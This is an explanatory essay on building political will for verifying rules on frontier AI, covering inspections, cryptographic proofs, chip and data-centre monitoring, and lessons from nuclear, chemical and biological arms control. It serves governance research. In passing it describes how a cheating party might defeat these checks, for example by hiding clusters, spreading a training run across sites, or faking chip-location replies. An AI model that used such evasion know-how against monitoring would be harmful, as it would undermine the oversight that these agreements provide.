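# Building political will for AI verification in governments, companies and international agreements

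## What AI verification is and whose consent it needs

AI verification means checking whether a company or state follows the rules it has accepted for advanced artificial intelligence. These rules might cap the size of a training run (the long computation in which a model learns from data), require safety tests before a release, or keep certain chips out of certain countries. Methods range from inspector visits to power meters on server racks. The party being checked is usually a government or a frontier developer (a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability).

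Interest in AI verification comes from a bargaining problem. A government that slows its own AI work while a rival presses on may end up weaker and no safer, so it has little reason to hold back unless it can tell whether the rival is holding back too. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who would both gain from cooperating fail to do so because neither can rely on the other. Companies face a similar problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) cites developers that rushed releases and fell short of their own safety commitments, which it attributes partly to a lack of rules that anyone checks.

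### What counts as verification

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification as processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following agreed rules, mostly by detecting violations. Some chance of undetected cheating, called residual uncertainty, remains however many checks the parties agree on, and no instrument can determine how much of it a government should accept. *Proving the Negative*, a War on the Rocks essay on arms control and AI, gives an example from 1963. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven, but neither number came from a seismologist.

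Transparency means that the developer publishes information. It helps, but outsiders still have to take the developer's word. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that publishing more would not solve this, because many details that bear on safety are rightly confidential and many need an expert to interpret them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also holds, in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), that self-reporting cannot replace outside oversight. With verification, someone other than the developer gets access to the evidence, often without making it public.

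Evaluation measures what a model can do or how it behaves. Brundage and colleagues reserve "verification" for confirming a specific claim, such as the amount of computing used in a training run; the audits they propose do both. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the US Commerce Department's testing centre, then known as CAISI, examine their models. The centre claimed to have completed about 40 evaluations by then, according to the Romanian newspaper Jurnalul, in *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech*. Such tests can show that a model gives real help with a cyberattack, but they can show that a company kept a rule only if the rule concerns test results and the testers know that the model they examined is the one the company will release.

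Enforcement begins once a check has found a breach, and may mean fines, sanctions or loss of access to chips. Some devices could both verify and enforce, such as a chip that reports on its work and stops running if it has no licence. Baker and colleagues advise caution with these because whoever controls the shutdown has a good deal of power, and they suggest that several parties should have to approve any use of it. A party that refuses an inspection is an awkward case. In nuclear non-proliferation, inspectors can presume the worst from a refusal, and Baker and colleagues note that an AI agreement could also define refusal itself as a violation.

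A verification regime consists of the rules, the checks, the body that carries out the checks, and the consequences of a breach. Even a perfect regime cannot make up for a bad rule. For example, an inspector may prove that a training run stayed under the agreed limit without knowing whether that limit makes anyone safer.

### Three families of checks

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) sorts the available approaches into oversight, proof and infrastructure. Each can be assessed against the four questions that, according to Baker and colleagues, an inspecting party wants answered: whether the developer made its models in the way it declared, whether those models have the properties that the rules require, whether known data centres did undeclared work, and whether anyone is running a hidden data centre.

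Oversight relies on inspectors who visit sites, auditors who read internal records and interview staff, and whistleblowers who report what their employer wants to hide. Because these people can ask about anything, oversight can help answer all four questions, and can also uncover things that leave no trace in a computation, such as whether managers overruled the safety team before a release. But the answers may be unreliable. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits, from the lowest, where the auditor depends heavily on what the company supplies, to the highest, where the auditor can rule out serious deception by the company. They place the best current practice at the lowest level and consider the top two out of reach for now. Whistleblower programmes and interviews are simple and have long precedent, but Baker and colleagues rate their effectiveness as unclear,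 because it depends on how many people are in on a violation, how loyal they are and how well they lie.

A developer can give the other side evidence that is hard to fake instead of asking it to trust the developer's word. During training, the developer's machines produce a cryptographic commitment, a short string derived from the code, the data and the model. The string reveals nothing about those files, but it prevents the developer from later passing off different files as the originals. Afterwards the developer brings the files to a data centre that both sides have inspected and secured. Software there confirms that the files match the commitment, repeats part of the training to see whether it gets the same result, and reports to the other side only whether the developer kept the rule. In the general form that Lawfare describes, one party runs agreed code on its private data, and the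 other can be certain of the result without seeing the data. Such evidence can establish that a model came from the declared code and data, that the run stayed within a limit, or that the tested model is the one in use, but it does not cover runs that nobody declared. In practice, Scher and Thiergart call the mutually trusted computing site "a tall order", and Baker and colleagues list as an open problem how to detect code and data that a cheat has designed to survive a partial re-run.

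Infrastructure checks monitor the hardware used to train AI. Training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of computing power, or compute, which comes from physical chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that large clusters are easier to monitor than data or algorithms, and that one company, TSMC, makes roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Inspectors can count the chips in a building and leave cameras behind. They can also estimate a chip's location by timing its replies to servers in known places, since a slow reply suggests a distant chip, although a thief who extracts the chip's secret key can fake the reply. Power meters and taps on network cables show roughly how heavily the chips are being used. Inspectors can then do what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, which can supply 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the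 operator can show that 7 million went to permitted work, inspectors need to determine whether the remaining 200,000 would be enough for a forbidden training run. Infrastructure checks can therefore catch undeclared work at a known site and, if chips are tracked from the factory onward, make a hidden site harder to equip. They reveal little about whether a model is safe. They also get harder as developers learn to spread one training run over many places, in which case inspectors may have to watch sites with as few as 5,000 chips.

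Much of AI verification is not ready. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. Even then, they expect only limited progress on verifying rules for AI-enabled weapons. The UN board found that experts disagree more widely about checks built into hardware, with estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. Sending inspectors requires little technology and can begin at once, and Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often make up for missing technology.

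The less the verification tools can do, the more access someone has to grant. An inspector in a data centre may then learn military or commercial secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement, and this exposure harms the inspected side. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative remarks that a scheme good enough for road-traffic statistics would be impractical for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula.

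### Political will in five steps

Scher and Thiergart define political will as "committed support from key decision-makers" and assume for their analysis that it exists. Harack and colleagues warn that without it, AI computations will stay largely unverifiable. Neither helps an observer tell whether a given government has political will. A more usable definition is that the parties whose consent is needed are ready to accept the burdens of a check and keep it in force. Their actions show this readiness, and five kinds of action can serve as a scale for it.

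1. A declaration. On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a statement, with 22 political leaders behind it, that asked UN members to explore an institution able to set standards and enable verification, as the Hindustan Times reported in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. Signing cost them little.
2. Money for research. A grant to build and attack a prototype network tap, one of the projects on Baker and colleagues' list, would qualify. A request for such a grant would not.
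3. Voluntary adoption. The companies behind the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement with the Trump administration, undertook to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.
4. A legal duty. The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require a way to confirm where exported AI chips are.
5. An agreement with inspections. The working model is nuclear: the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that states do not divert nuclear technology to military use, and Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, examines its methods one by one as a guide for AI. For AI itself there are only drafts, among them a proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) for a coalition under US and Chinese leadership that would restrict the scale of training.

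The scale runs roughly from what is easiest to abandon to what is hardest, but the steps need not come in order. A legislature may impose a duty on companies that never volunteered. A company that let auditors in last year can also shut them out this year, so the definition includes keeping a check in force.

### Who has to agree

A head of government can sign a declaration alone. The later steps need more people, and each of them has something to lose.

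| Level | Whose consent | What they fear | What they could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| International | Heads of government | Restraint that a rival does not match; giving up a lead they expect to last | Warning of a rival's large training runs; deals that mistrust now rules out |
| International | Security agencies | Inspectors or devices that reveal the location, capacity or military use of computing | Better information about a rival's data centres than spying alone provides |
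| International | Ratifying legislatures | Undetected cheating, and the blame for it | Evidence of compliance to show to voters |
| National | Ministries | Expense, a shortage of experts, a slower domestic industry | Independent facts about the systems they buy and regulate |
| National | Legislative committees | Handing an advantage to foreign competitors | Stronger means of catching smugglers and careless developers |
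| National | Courts | Duties too vague to apply; forced disclosure of trade secrets | A documented standard against which to judge negligence |
| Company | Boards | Liability for what an audit uncovers | Notice of faults before they become costly incidents |
| Company | Chief executives | Delay, leaks, and costs that less careful rivals avoid | An edge in bidding for government and business contracts |
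| Company | Investors | Lower returns if only some firms pay for checks | Cheaper due diligence; risks that insurers will cover |
| Company | Staff | Retaliation for speaking up | Protected ways to report, and some assurance about rival companies |

For companies, the gains are mostly those that Brundage and colleagues set out. They acknowledge that if only some developers accept audits, the responsible ones bear the expense and the public remains exposed to risks from the rest. A whistleblower programme needs the cooperation of staff more than that of their employer. A bill on chip smuggling that the US Senate passed in May 2026 would offer whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the fines collected and protect them from dismissal, according to Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

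Among states, the fear of losing a lead may be the hardest to answer. War on the Rocks argues that a state that is behind would welcome advance warning of its rival's training runs, but a leader that expects a lasting advantage has no incentive to provide it. Baker and colleagues found a similar worry in Congress, where senior members from both parties opposed prominent safety proposals, at times arguing that strict rules would let China catch up.

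Consent at one level does not guarantee consent at the next, and a single office can delay a measure. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the Chip Security Act still needed one committee chairman's agreement after the leaders of both chambers of Congress had approved attaching it to the annual defence bill.

By early December 2026, governments had taken the first step more than once. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft had also joined a non-binding, French-led statement, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* The clearest evidence on research funding came from requests, such as the still-standing recommendation by IFP, a Washington think tank, that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Voluntary adoption had begun, but the Accord's deadline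 for hiring auditors was still weeks away. Some places had legal duties, but these relied heavily on self-reporting, and the Chip Security Act was not yet law. No two states had agreed to inspect each other's AI development.

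## Why governments resist being inspected

A state that intends to keep an agreement may still refuse to let anyone check. In 1963, Moscow and Washington disagreed over whether a test ban should allow three or seven inspections a year. The dispute arose because seismometers could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so some visits were necessary, but every visit was also an opportunity to spy. Mark Daley, writing in War on the Rocks in August 2026, notes that the two governments also differed over inspection procedures and treaty language. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that needed intrusive checks.

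### What else an inspector learns

Rivals who arm against each other could in principle negotiate the same outcome and save the money, but they seldom do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that the inspections such a deal would need reveal too much. Inspections could remove the fear of secret cheating, which is the usual explanation for why these deals are rare, but an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack the base.

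Their model has two states, one that might arm and one that monitors it. (In Coe and Vaynman's online appendix both sides can arm, and the main results still hold.) In each round the monitoring state offers a settlement of whatever the two are disputing, and the other state decides whether to admit inspectors and whether to arm in secret. A deal that relies only on spies and satellites is possible if

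δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given round, G is how much better off the cheating state would be with the new weapon than under punishment, and k is the cost of trying. The left-hand side is what the cheating state risks losing. S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or a war, which is the most that one can offer the other as a reward for compliance. The cheating state loses that reward if the weapon appears, or if the effort fails and monitoring detects it, which happens with probability τ. The discount factor δ, a number below 1, makes next round's payoffs count for less than today's.

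If spies and satellites leave τ too low, inspectors can raise it. There must be enough inspection to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state learns enough to do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the deal. When secrets are close to the thing under inspection, the inspection needed to deter cheating can reveal too much, and then no level of inspection will work. If inspections exposed no secrets, a deal would always be available in the model, however strong the temptation to cheat, and the monitoring would never have to be perfect.

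Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. To confirm the suspension, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for hiding the weapons programmes and for guarding Saddam. Meanwhile, the United States was supporting efforts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq obstructed visits mainly at the palaces and the Office, and senior US officials mistook this for a sign of hidden weapons.

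Governments may also resist inspection to hide weakness. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspectors, since nobody could build a battleship unnoticed. Armies and air forces were harder to limit, because states could quickly put civilian factories and conscripts to military use. France insisted on inspections. Britain refused, partly because its military stocks had run so low that a visit would have shown France how little a British promise of protection was worth. The First Lord of the Admiralty spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard". A government with fewer working AI chips than its rivals suppose would have a similar motive to refuse.

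The arms races in Coe and Vaynman's three settings (Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War) account for almost 40% of world military spending over two centuries. That share shows how large the races were, but not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Others see a different main obstacle. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, holds that whether adversaries will negotiate at all comes before how to enforce a deal. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, goes further, arguing that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants stability and its rivals want to upset it. Coe and Vaynman partly answer this by arguing that the other side's aims do not matter if monitoring catches cheating at once. That is a reason to trust a deal once it exists, but an ambitious state would still have to want one.

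### A worked example

Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off. The arithmetic simply counts exposure as a loss for the inspected state, whereas Coe and Vaynman model whether the inspecting state would exploit what it learned.

Let m be the intensity of monitoring, from 0 (none) to 1 (total). The chance of detecting a violation is p(m) = m. The harm to a state from exposure to inspectors is L(m) = 100m², so each increase in monitoring does more harm than the last. A state gains 30 by cheating, whether or not it is caught, and loses 50 if it is caught. Cheating therefore has no expected net gain when 50p is at least 30, or p is at least 0.6. At m = 0.6, the harm from exposure is 100 × 0.36 = 36.

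| Situation | Detection required | Exposure cost | State that values the deal at 40 | State that values the deal at 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original terms | 0.6 | 36 | Accepts (+4) | Refuses (−6) |
| Better tools halve the exposure | 0.6 | 18 | Accepts (+22) | Accepts (+12) |
| Critics then demand more detection | 0.8 | 32 | Accepts (+8) | Refuses (−2) |

Under the original terms, the less enthusiastic state can tolerate a detection chance of about 0.55 at most, just short of what deterrence needs. Better tools raise its limit to about 0.77, which makes a deal possible. Then critics in one state insist on 0.8, which is above that limit, so the deal fails even though neither state in this example plans to cheat and both would gain from the restraint itself.

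The critics may be reasonable, since anyone who values cheating at 40 instead of 30 gets 0.8 by the same arithmetic. But when checks are mutual, a demand for more assurance in one country exposes both countries more. Coe and Vaynman argue that this explains much of the domestic fighting over arms control, as each side refuses the intrusive monitoring that would satisfy the other side's hawks. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) puts avoiding worst-case thinking first among the lessons that nuclear verification holds for AI.

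### Where AI data centres fall

How much more a government must reveal to give inspectors more assurance depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes technologies on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on physical appearance, how far the two development paths overlap, where and how states deploy the technology, and how fast they can convert one version into the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need more access when uses are hard to distinguish, and a given amount of access reveals more when integration is high.

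Civilian and military nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, since one enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But nuclear technology has few uses and is usually kept separate from everything else, so inspectors learn little about a country's other forces, and many states have accepted inspections. Warships, by contrast, are widespread, and visits to shipyards would reveal a lot. But spies can tell a battleship from a freighter, so the interwar naval treaties did not include inspections.

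Governments struggle to agree on arms control when a technology is widely used and its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone". Satellites entered it in the 1970s, as armed forces and companies came to depend on them and spacecraft became able to dock with one another. A craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons, and that disclosing information through inspections could create "an unacceptable risk". Three rounds of talks failed. Of the five dead-zone technologies that Vaynman and Volpe examine, only biological weapons have a treaty limiting them, and it has no verification protocol.

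The military and civilian versions of a technology can also grow more distinct over time. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, in large part because Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened silos and looked different from space rockets on their open pads. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed on limits. Better satellites helped, as Coe and Vaynman stress, but Vaynman and Volpe find that the rockets themselves had become easier to tell apart.

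They expect AI to fall in the dead zone because the signs of what a system is for are buried in its code, and because both armies and companies will build AI into many other products. This is a forecast by analogy. Their data cover 24 technologies in 29 episodes, and they coded 23 of the episodes as strongly supporting the theory. But they leave out anything that cannot serve as a weapon or carry one, such as microprocessors. They think most of the excluded technologies would also be dead-zone cases, but concede that states had little to gain from limiting those in the first place.

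A large data centre is hard to hide, but it is also hard for inspectors to find out what it is doing. The same chips can train a medical model or a targeting model, and an operator switches between them by loading different software. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a person standing next to a computer learns "essentially nothing" about its computations without special tools. An ordinary visit can therefore reveal a data centre's location and size without showing what it is being used for, which is the main question.

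Civilian and military uses of AI are also highly integrated. One cluster may run permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. According to Daley, a monitor checking the size of a single training run might also learn how fast the country can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work, and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process.

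Judged by its use, a shared data centre therefore falls in the dead zone. Two choices could change that. The first is to base rules on the amount of computing rather than its purpose. If every run above some size must be declared, inspectors do not have to decide whether a run is military, but civilian industry bears a burden too. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option from the interwar years, a ban on making any mechanised vehicles, which would have been easier to monitor but would have badly harmed the civilian economy. The second is to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, which Harack and colleagues include among their best practices for verification.

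Vaynman and Volpe suggest restricting what states do with AI instead of what they possess. Outsiders can see the effects of an action without entering a laboratory, but only after the damage is done.

### Separating the signal from the secrets

Negotiators have sometimes found ways to check one fact while revealing very little else. Early in the talks on intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept its own proposal because Soviet inspectors would see too much. Later it proposed monitoring a single missile factory with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) recounts how radiation detectors did a similar job under the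 resulting treaty, distinguishing the banned SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which had the same first stage but a different neutron reading. No such signal shows whether a trained AI model would escalate a conflict or disobey an order.

Daley wants AI verification to have the property that made those sensors acceptable, which he calls filterability. The system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, rather than rely on inspectors' promises to ignore what they happen to see. The inspected state should also be able to confirm what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. His test case is an agreement under which the United States and China must each declare large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them. Laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters would keep tamper-evident records of chip use. A jointly run secretariat would compare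 narrow extracts from those records with chip inventories, and ask for access when it found a discrepancy.

Daley's main claim is that the problems make one another worse. More assurance requires more exposure, so the parties limit what the inspectors see. That leaves uncertainty, which domestic opponents use to demand more assurance. Better AI adds a difficulty that nuclear negotiators never faced, because a system that is good at spotting a forbidden training run is also good at drawing conclusions from harmless-looking data. A series of simple compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Combined with satellite images, power use and job advertisements, it might reveal when the next model is due. The other side can also store the data and analyse them again years later with a better system.

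In the worked example, the exposure cost can rise after the deal is signed. Suppose better tools have lowered it to 18 and both states have signed. If new analysis later makes the same reports two-thirds more revealing, the exposure cost returns to 30, and the less enthusiastic state no longer gains anything from the deal.

The methods of cheating also change, and they call for different remedies. If a cluster is hidden, inspectors have to find it. If a training run is spread across several companies or countries, they have to add up the computing used in each place, because each part may look innocent. More efficient algorithms are even harder to deal with, because a developer could stay under the agreed computing limit and still build something the agreement was meant to catch.

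Partial checks could end this spiral, and governments have accepted them before. IPG-Journal's *Kein Wille, keine Kontrolle* notes that even the New START treaty between the United States and Russia never opened the whole of either arsenal to inspection. The article sees a lack of political will as a bigger obstacle than the technology, and proposes that countries submit only their riskiest models and data for testing. This would considerably reduce exposure, but someone would still have to make sure that the riskiest model is among those submitted.

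Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work and that treaties may have to cover it, but they are still more hopeful than Vaynman and Volpe. Their optimism depends on privacy-preserving tools that nobody has yet built at the necessary scale. Daley says it "remains conjecture" whether the filtering these tools do can withstand a hostile state, which seems the fairest description for now.

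### States that expect to win

Better filtering will not persuade a government that does not want restraint. A leading state that expects a lasting and decisive advantage would see a deal as worthless or harmful, and would refuse even free and perfectly private inspections. Some official language suggests this view. President Trump has said of the contest with China that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's latest five-year plan refers to seizing the "commanding heights" of science and technology, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). A state that is behind may also hold out. Vaynman and Volpe observed in 2023 that China seemed unwilling to consider arms control before it had caught up with the United States.

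But a leader can seldom be sure that its lead will last. In an extension of the worked example, again with invented numbers, a leader gains 40 from the deal if its lead turns out to be temporary and loses 60 if the lead would have been decisive. If its loss from exposure is 18, it should accept as long as it puts the chance of a decisive lead at 22% or less. If that loss is 36, the limit is 4%. Checks that expose less can therefore persuade a government that sees a moderate chance of a decisive lead, but not one that is confident of it.

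In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal remains possible even if one side could quickly acquire a decisive capability, as long as monitoring reveals nothing beyond compliance. The state with better prospects in the race gets better terms, and both save the cost of racing. I would not rely on this result for AI, because the model treats arming only as an expense, whereas a company that trains a powerful AI system also expects to sell it. Coe and Vaynman acknowledge that their model does not cover limits that also sacrifice civilian benefits.

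Somewhat encouragingly, Maurer (2018) finds in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that governments have pursued agreements for advantage as well as for stability or disarmament, sometimes all at once, as the Nixon administration did with the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. A leading state might therefore sign an agreement to restrain a rival's strengths or to keep third countries from catching up. But such limits would preserve its lead, so a rival may not want to sign.

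The United States and China have a more obvious common interest in preventing accidents, because being ahead in AI does not protect a country from a dangerous system that escapes control elsewhere. In their accounts of the September 2026 summit, China said that AI must stay under human control, and the United States announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. Neither the dialogue nor the channel includes any verification. Fear of accidents is also a better argument for checking safety precautions than for checking the size of training runs, and a government that trusts its own laboratories may want to inspect the other side's without opening its own to inspection.

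The most practical reply is to ask for less. Daley proposes replacing a cap with mutual warning, so that both states may keep building but neither is caught by surprise. A smaller bargain usually needs lighter checks. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons takes less monitoring than a limit of zero, because one hidden bomb matters less. In the worked example, if the gain from cheating falls from 30 to 20, the required chance of detection falls to 0.4 and the harm from exposure to 16, without any new technology. Any state that values a warning agreement at more than 16 would then accept it, whereas the original terms required a value of at least 36.

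However, an agreement that only provides warning would still require inspectors to look for undeclared training runs, which means tracking chips and watching data centres much as they would under a cap. A government convinced that it is about to win also has a particular reason to refuse, since it may be counting partly on surprise.

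## What won and lost support for inspections in arms control

The most intrusive inspections are not always the hardest to win support for. In 1988 the US Senate approved the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty by 93 votes to 5, although it let Soviet inspectors into American missile sites. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48. Both counts come from *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018). Panda calls verification under the INF Treaty extremely intrusive and the test-ban treaty's monitoring system entirely remote. Fear of exposure alone would predict the opposite results, so something else must also have influenced these votes.

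### Seismologists and the test ban

The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground tests because governments could not agree on inspections, and they went on arguing about whether instruments could detect violations of a full ban. In March 1976 Sweden submitted two working papers on the question to the disarmament conference in Geneva. On 22 July the conference set up a Group of Scientific Experts (Console, *The GSE Story*). The group, made up mostly of seismologists, worked on the question for twenty years.

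The group's task was to work out how countries could share data to detect seismic events and tell explosions from earthquakes, not to decide whether a ban was a good idea. That narrow brief allowed experts from rival blocs to agree even when their governments did not. In 1984 the chairman told the Conference on Disarmament that the group had adopted its third report unanimously (Conference on Disarmament, 1984). The group also tested its designs, and its third global trial began full operation on 1 January 1995, during the treaty negotiations. The planned monitoring system also included sensors for radioactivity, low-frequency sound in the air and sound under water. Ringdal (1996) judged that seismic monitoring was the most developed of the four methods, largely because of the group's work.

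None of this persuaded the Reagan administration, which refused to halt tests partly because it said nobody could verify a ban, according to a July 1986 press report, *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a private American environmental group, tried to demonstrate that verification was possible. On 28 May 1986 it agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to build three seismic stations around each country's main test site. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) put the first year's cost at $2.4 million. The permanent Soviet stations were to have seismometers in 300-foot boreholes that could detect explosions as small as a few tons on the test site.

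On the Soviet side, a handful of officials had to agree. The ruling Communist Party's Central Committee resolution *On building seismic stations in close vicinity to the USSR and USA* (9 July 1986), one page long, accepted a memo signed by the foreign and defence ministers, among others. It also ordered an interview in Pravda and television coverage from one of the stations. The American team set up the first station the same day, according to the project scientists' paper, *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*. Moscow gave up some secrecy around a test site and got good publicity in return.

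The American administration was less welcoming. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, criticised the project in public. The administration would let Soviet seismologists visit the Nevada sites only if they also watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, its preferred device for measuring large explosions. The House of Representatives was more receptive, and on 8 August it voted to cut off money for a year for all but the smallest tests, the first binding moratorium it had ever adopted. NRDC attributed the vote to moderates such as Les Aspin, who thought the stations might mark a change in Soviet attitudes. The measure was dropped in negotiations with the Senate.

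The Russian historians Amramina and Pilipenko argue in *Советско-американский проект* that the project restarted stalled talks by showing both governments that the methods worked and that the United States was mistaken in accusing the Soviet Union of violating a 1974 treaty, which capped tests at 150 kilotons. The Senate approved that treaty by 98 votes to 0 in 1990, but by then the two governments had run their own verification experiments at each other's test sites. The private stations probably deserve some of the credit, though nobody can say how much.

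### Missile inspectors on both sides

The INF Treaty, signed in December 1987, abolished a class of land-based missiles. It allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year for three years, then 15 a year for five years and 10 a year for another five, or 185 in all. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), the United States created the On-Site Inspection Agency in 1988, which trained American inspectors and escorted Soviet inspectors around American sites. The agency therefore employed both people who wanted to see more in the Soviet Union and people who had to limit what the Soviets saw in the United States.

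Republican senators might have blocked the INF Treaty, but 91% of those who voted supported it. *To Agree or Not to Agree* (Goldfien 2025) attributes this largely to Ronald Reagan's reputation. Voters know less than their leaders about a rival's intentions, so they look at who is recommending the deal. A known hard-liner would seem unlikely to want one unless it was safe. Mikhail Gorbachev had the opposite reputation, but he could act on his preferences because he did not face competitive elections. His eagerness for a deal also made him an attractive partner for Reagan. Goldfien finds the same pairing in the peace between Egypt and Israel in the late 1970s, with Menachem Begin as the elected hawk and Anwar Sadat as the unelected dove. Both cases ended in success, so they cannot show that other pairings would have failed.

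### Chemical plants and biological laboratories

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 needed consent from private companies, because its inspectors visit commercial plants as well as military depots. From the late 1980s, governments held trial inspections at working plants to learn what inspectors needed to see and how companies could protect their recipes. The main American industry association helped shape the rules and then lobbied for ratification. It also had a commercial motive, because the convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined.

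Companies and governments gave up a lot under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If one member accuses another of cheating, inspectors can arrive at short notice, and the accused state cannot refuse. The convention's executive council can stop the visit only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. In return, as Wasil and colleagues note, members receive help with the peaceful uses of chemistry.

The US Senate approved the convention in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. President Clinton had inherited the treaty from a Republican, George H. W. Bush, but still had to accept 28 conditions before the Republican leader, Trent Lott, would vote for it.

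The case for inspections was, if anything, stronger for biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 did not provide for inspections. From 1973 to 1991 the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme, Biopreparat, with more than 50,000 staff, and the West learned how large it was only from defectors in 1989 and 1992. In 1991 the convention's members appointed experts to examine possible checks, and negotiators later drafted a verification protocol, which the United States rejected in 2001.

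Ambassador Donald Mahley, the US representative, complained that a cheat could still hide major work in "legitimately undeclared facilities". Wasil and colleagues also mention American concerns about companies' secrets, and War on the Rocks adds disputes over biodefence programmes and export controls. These objections conflicted, because giving inspectors enough access to satisfy Mahley would have worried companies and biodefence laboratories even more.

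More trial inspections might not have solved this. A chemical inspector can look for listed compounds, but a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons. The same building may also hold valuable, unrelated processes. Still, the chemical negotiators had shown that companies will accept visits when they help write the rules and would lose business by staying outside the treaty. The biological negotiators had no comparable trade penalty.

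### The test-ban vote of 1999

The test ban had about the best technical preparation of any arms control agreement when it reached the Senate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, supported it, and Clinton had promised to fund a programme to keep American warheads reliable without tests. No Democrat voted against it, but only 7% of Republicans voted for it, so it fell short of the two-thirds majority it needed. Even Richard Lugar, a leading Republican supporter of arms control, opposed it. Bower (2008) records that many saw the vote as the worst foreign policy defeat of Clinton's presidency.

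The seismologists had persuaded other experts and eventually most governments, but they had not given conservative senators a reason to side with a Democratic president.

### Why hawks find consent cheaper

Kreps and colleagues offer an explanation of how such votes turn out. They begin with a simple formula for how satisfied a politician is with the country's military spending:

U = (1 − m) + γ × m / (m + r)

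Here m is the share of national resources that goes to the military, and r is the same share for the rival. The first part is what remains for everything else. The second is the country's share of whatever the two states are competing over, which depends on their relative spending. γ measures how much the politician cares about that competition, so it is higher for hawks than for doves.

Suppose both states spend 4% and a treaty would cut both to 2% (these numbers are invented). A hawk with γ = 0.16 scores 1.04 now, 1.06 if both sides comply, and about 1.03 if the rival cheats and stays at 4%. The hawk should sign only if the rival is likely to comply. A dove with γ = 0.09 scores 1.005 now and 1.01 even if the rival cheats, so it wants to cut spending anyway and would sign whether or not it expects the rival to comply.

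In the model, the president knows whether the deal is safe, including whether its verification works, but most senators do not. They can trust a hawkish president's signature because a hawk would not sign a bad deal, but they learn very little from a dovish president's signature. A dovish president can reassure them by winning the endorsement of a senator who specialises in defence, has the same information as the president and is harder to please. These senators know their support is valuable, and in return they usually demand more spending on weapons that the treaty does not cover.

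An endorsement can persuade other senators even if it was bought. The specialist would want more for endorsing a dangerous treaty than a safe one, so other senators can judge the danger by the price. Kreps and colleagues call this extra cost the ratification premium. In their model, a dove can nearly always pay it but may decide that the treaty is not worth the money.

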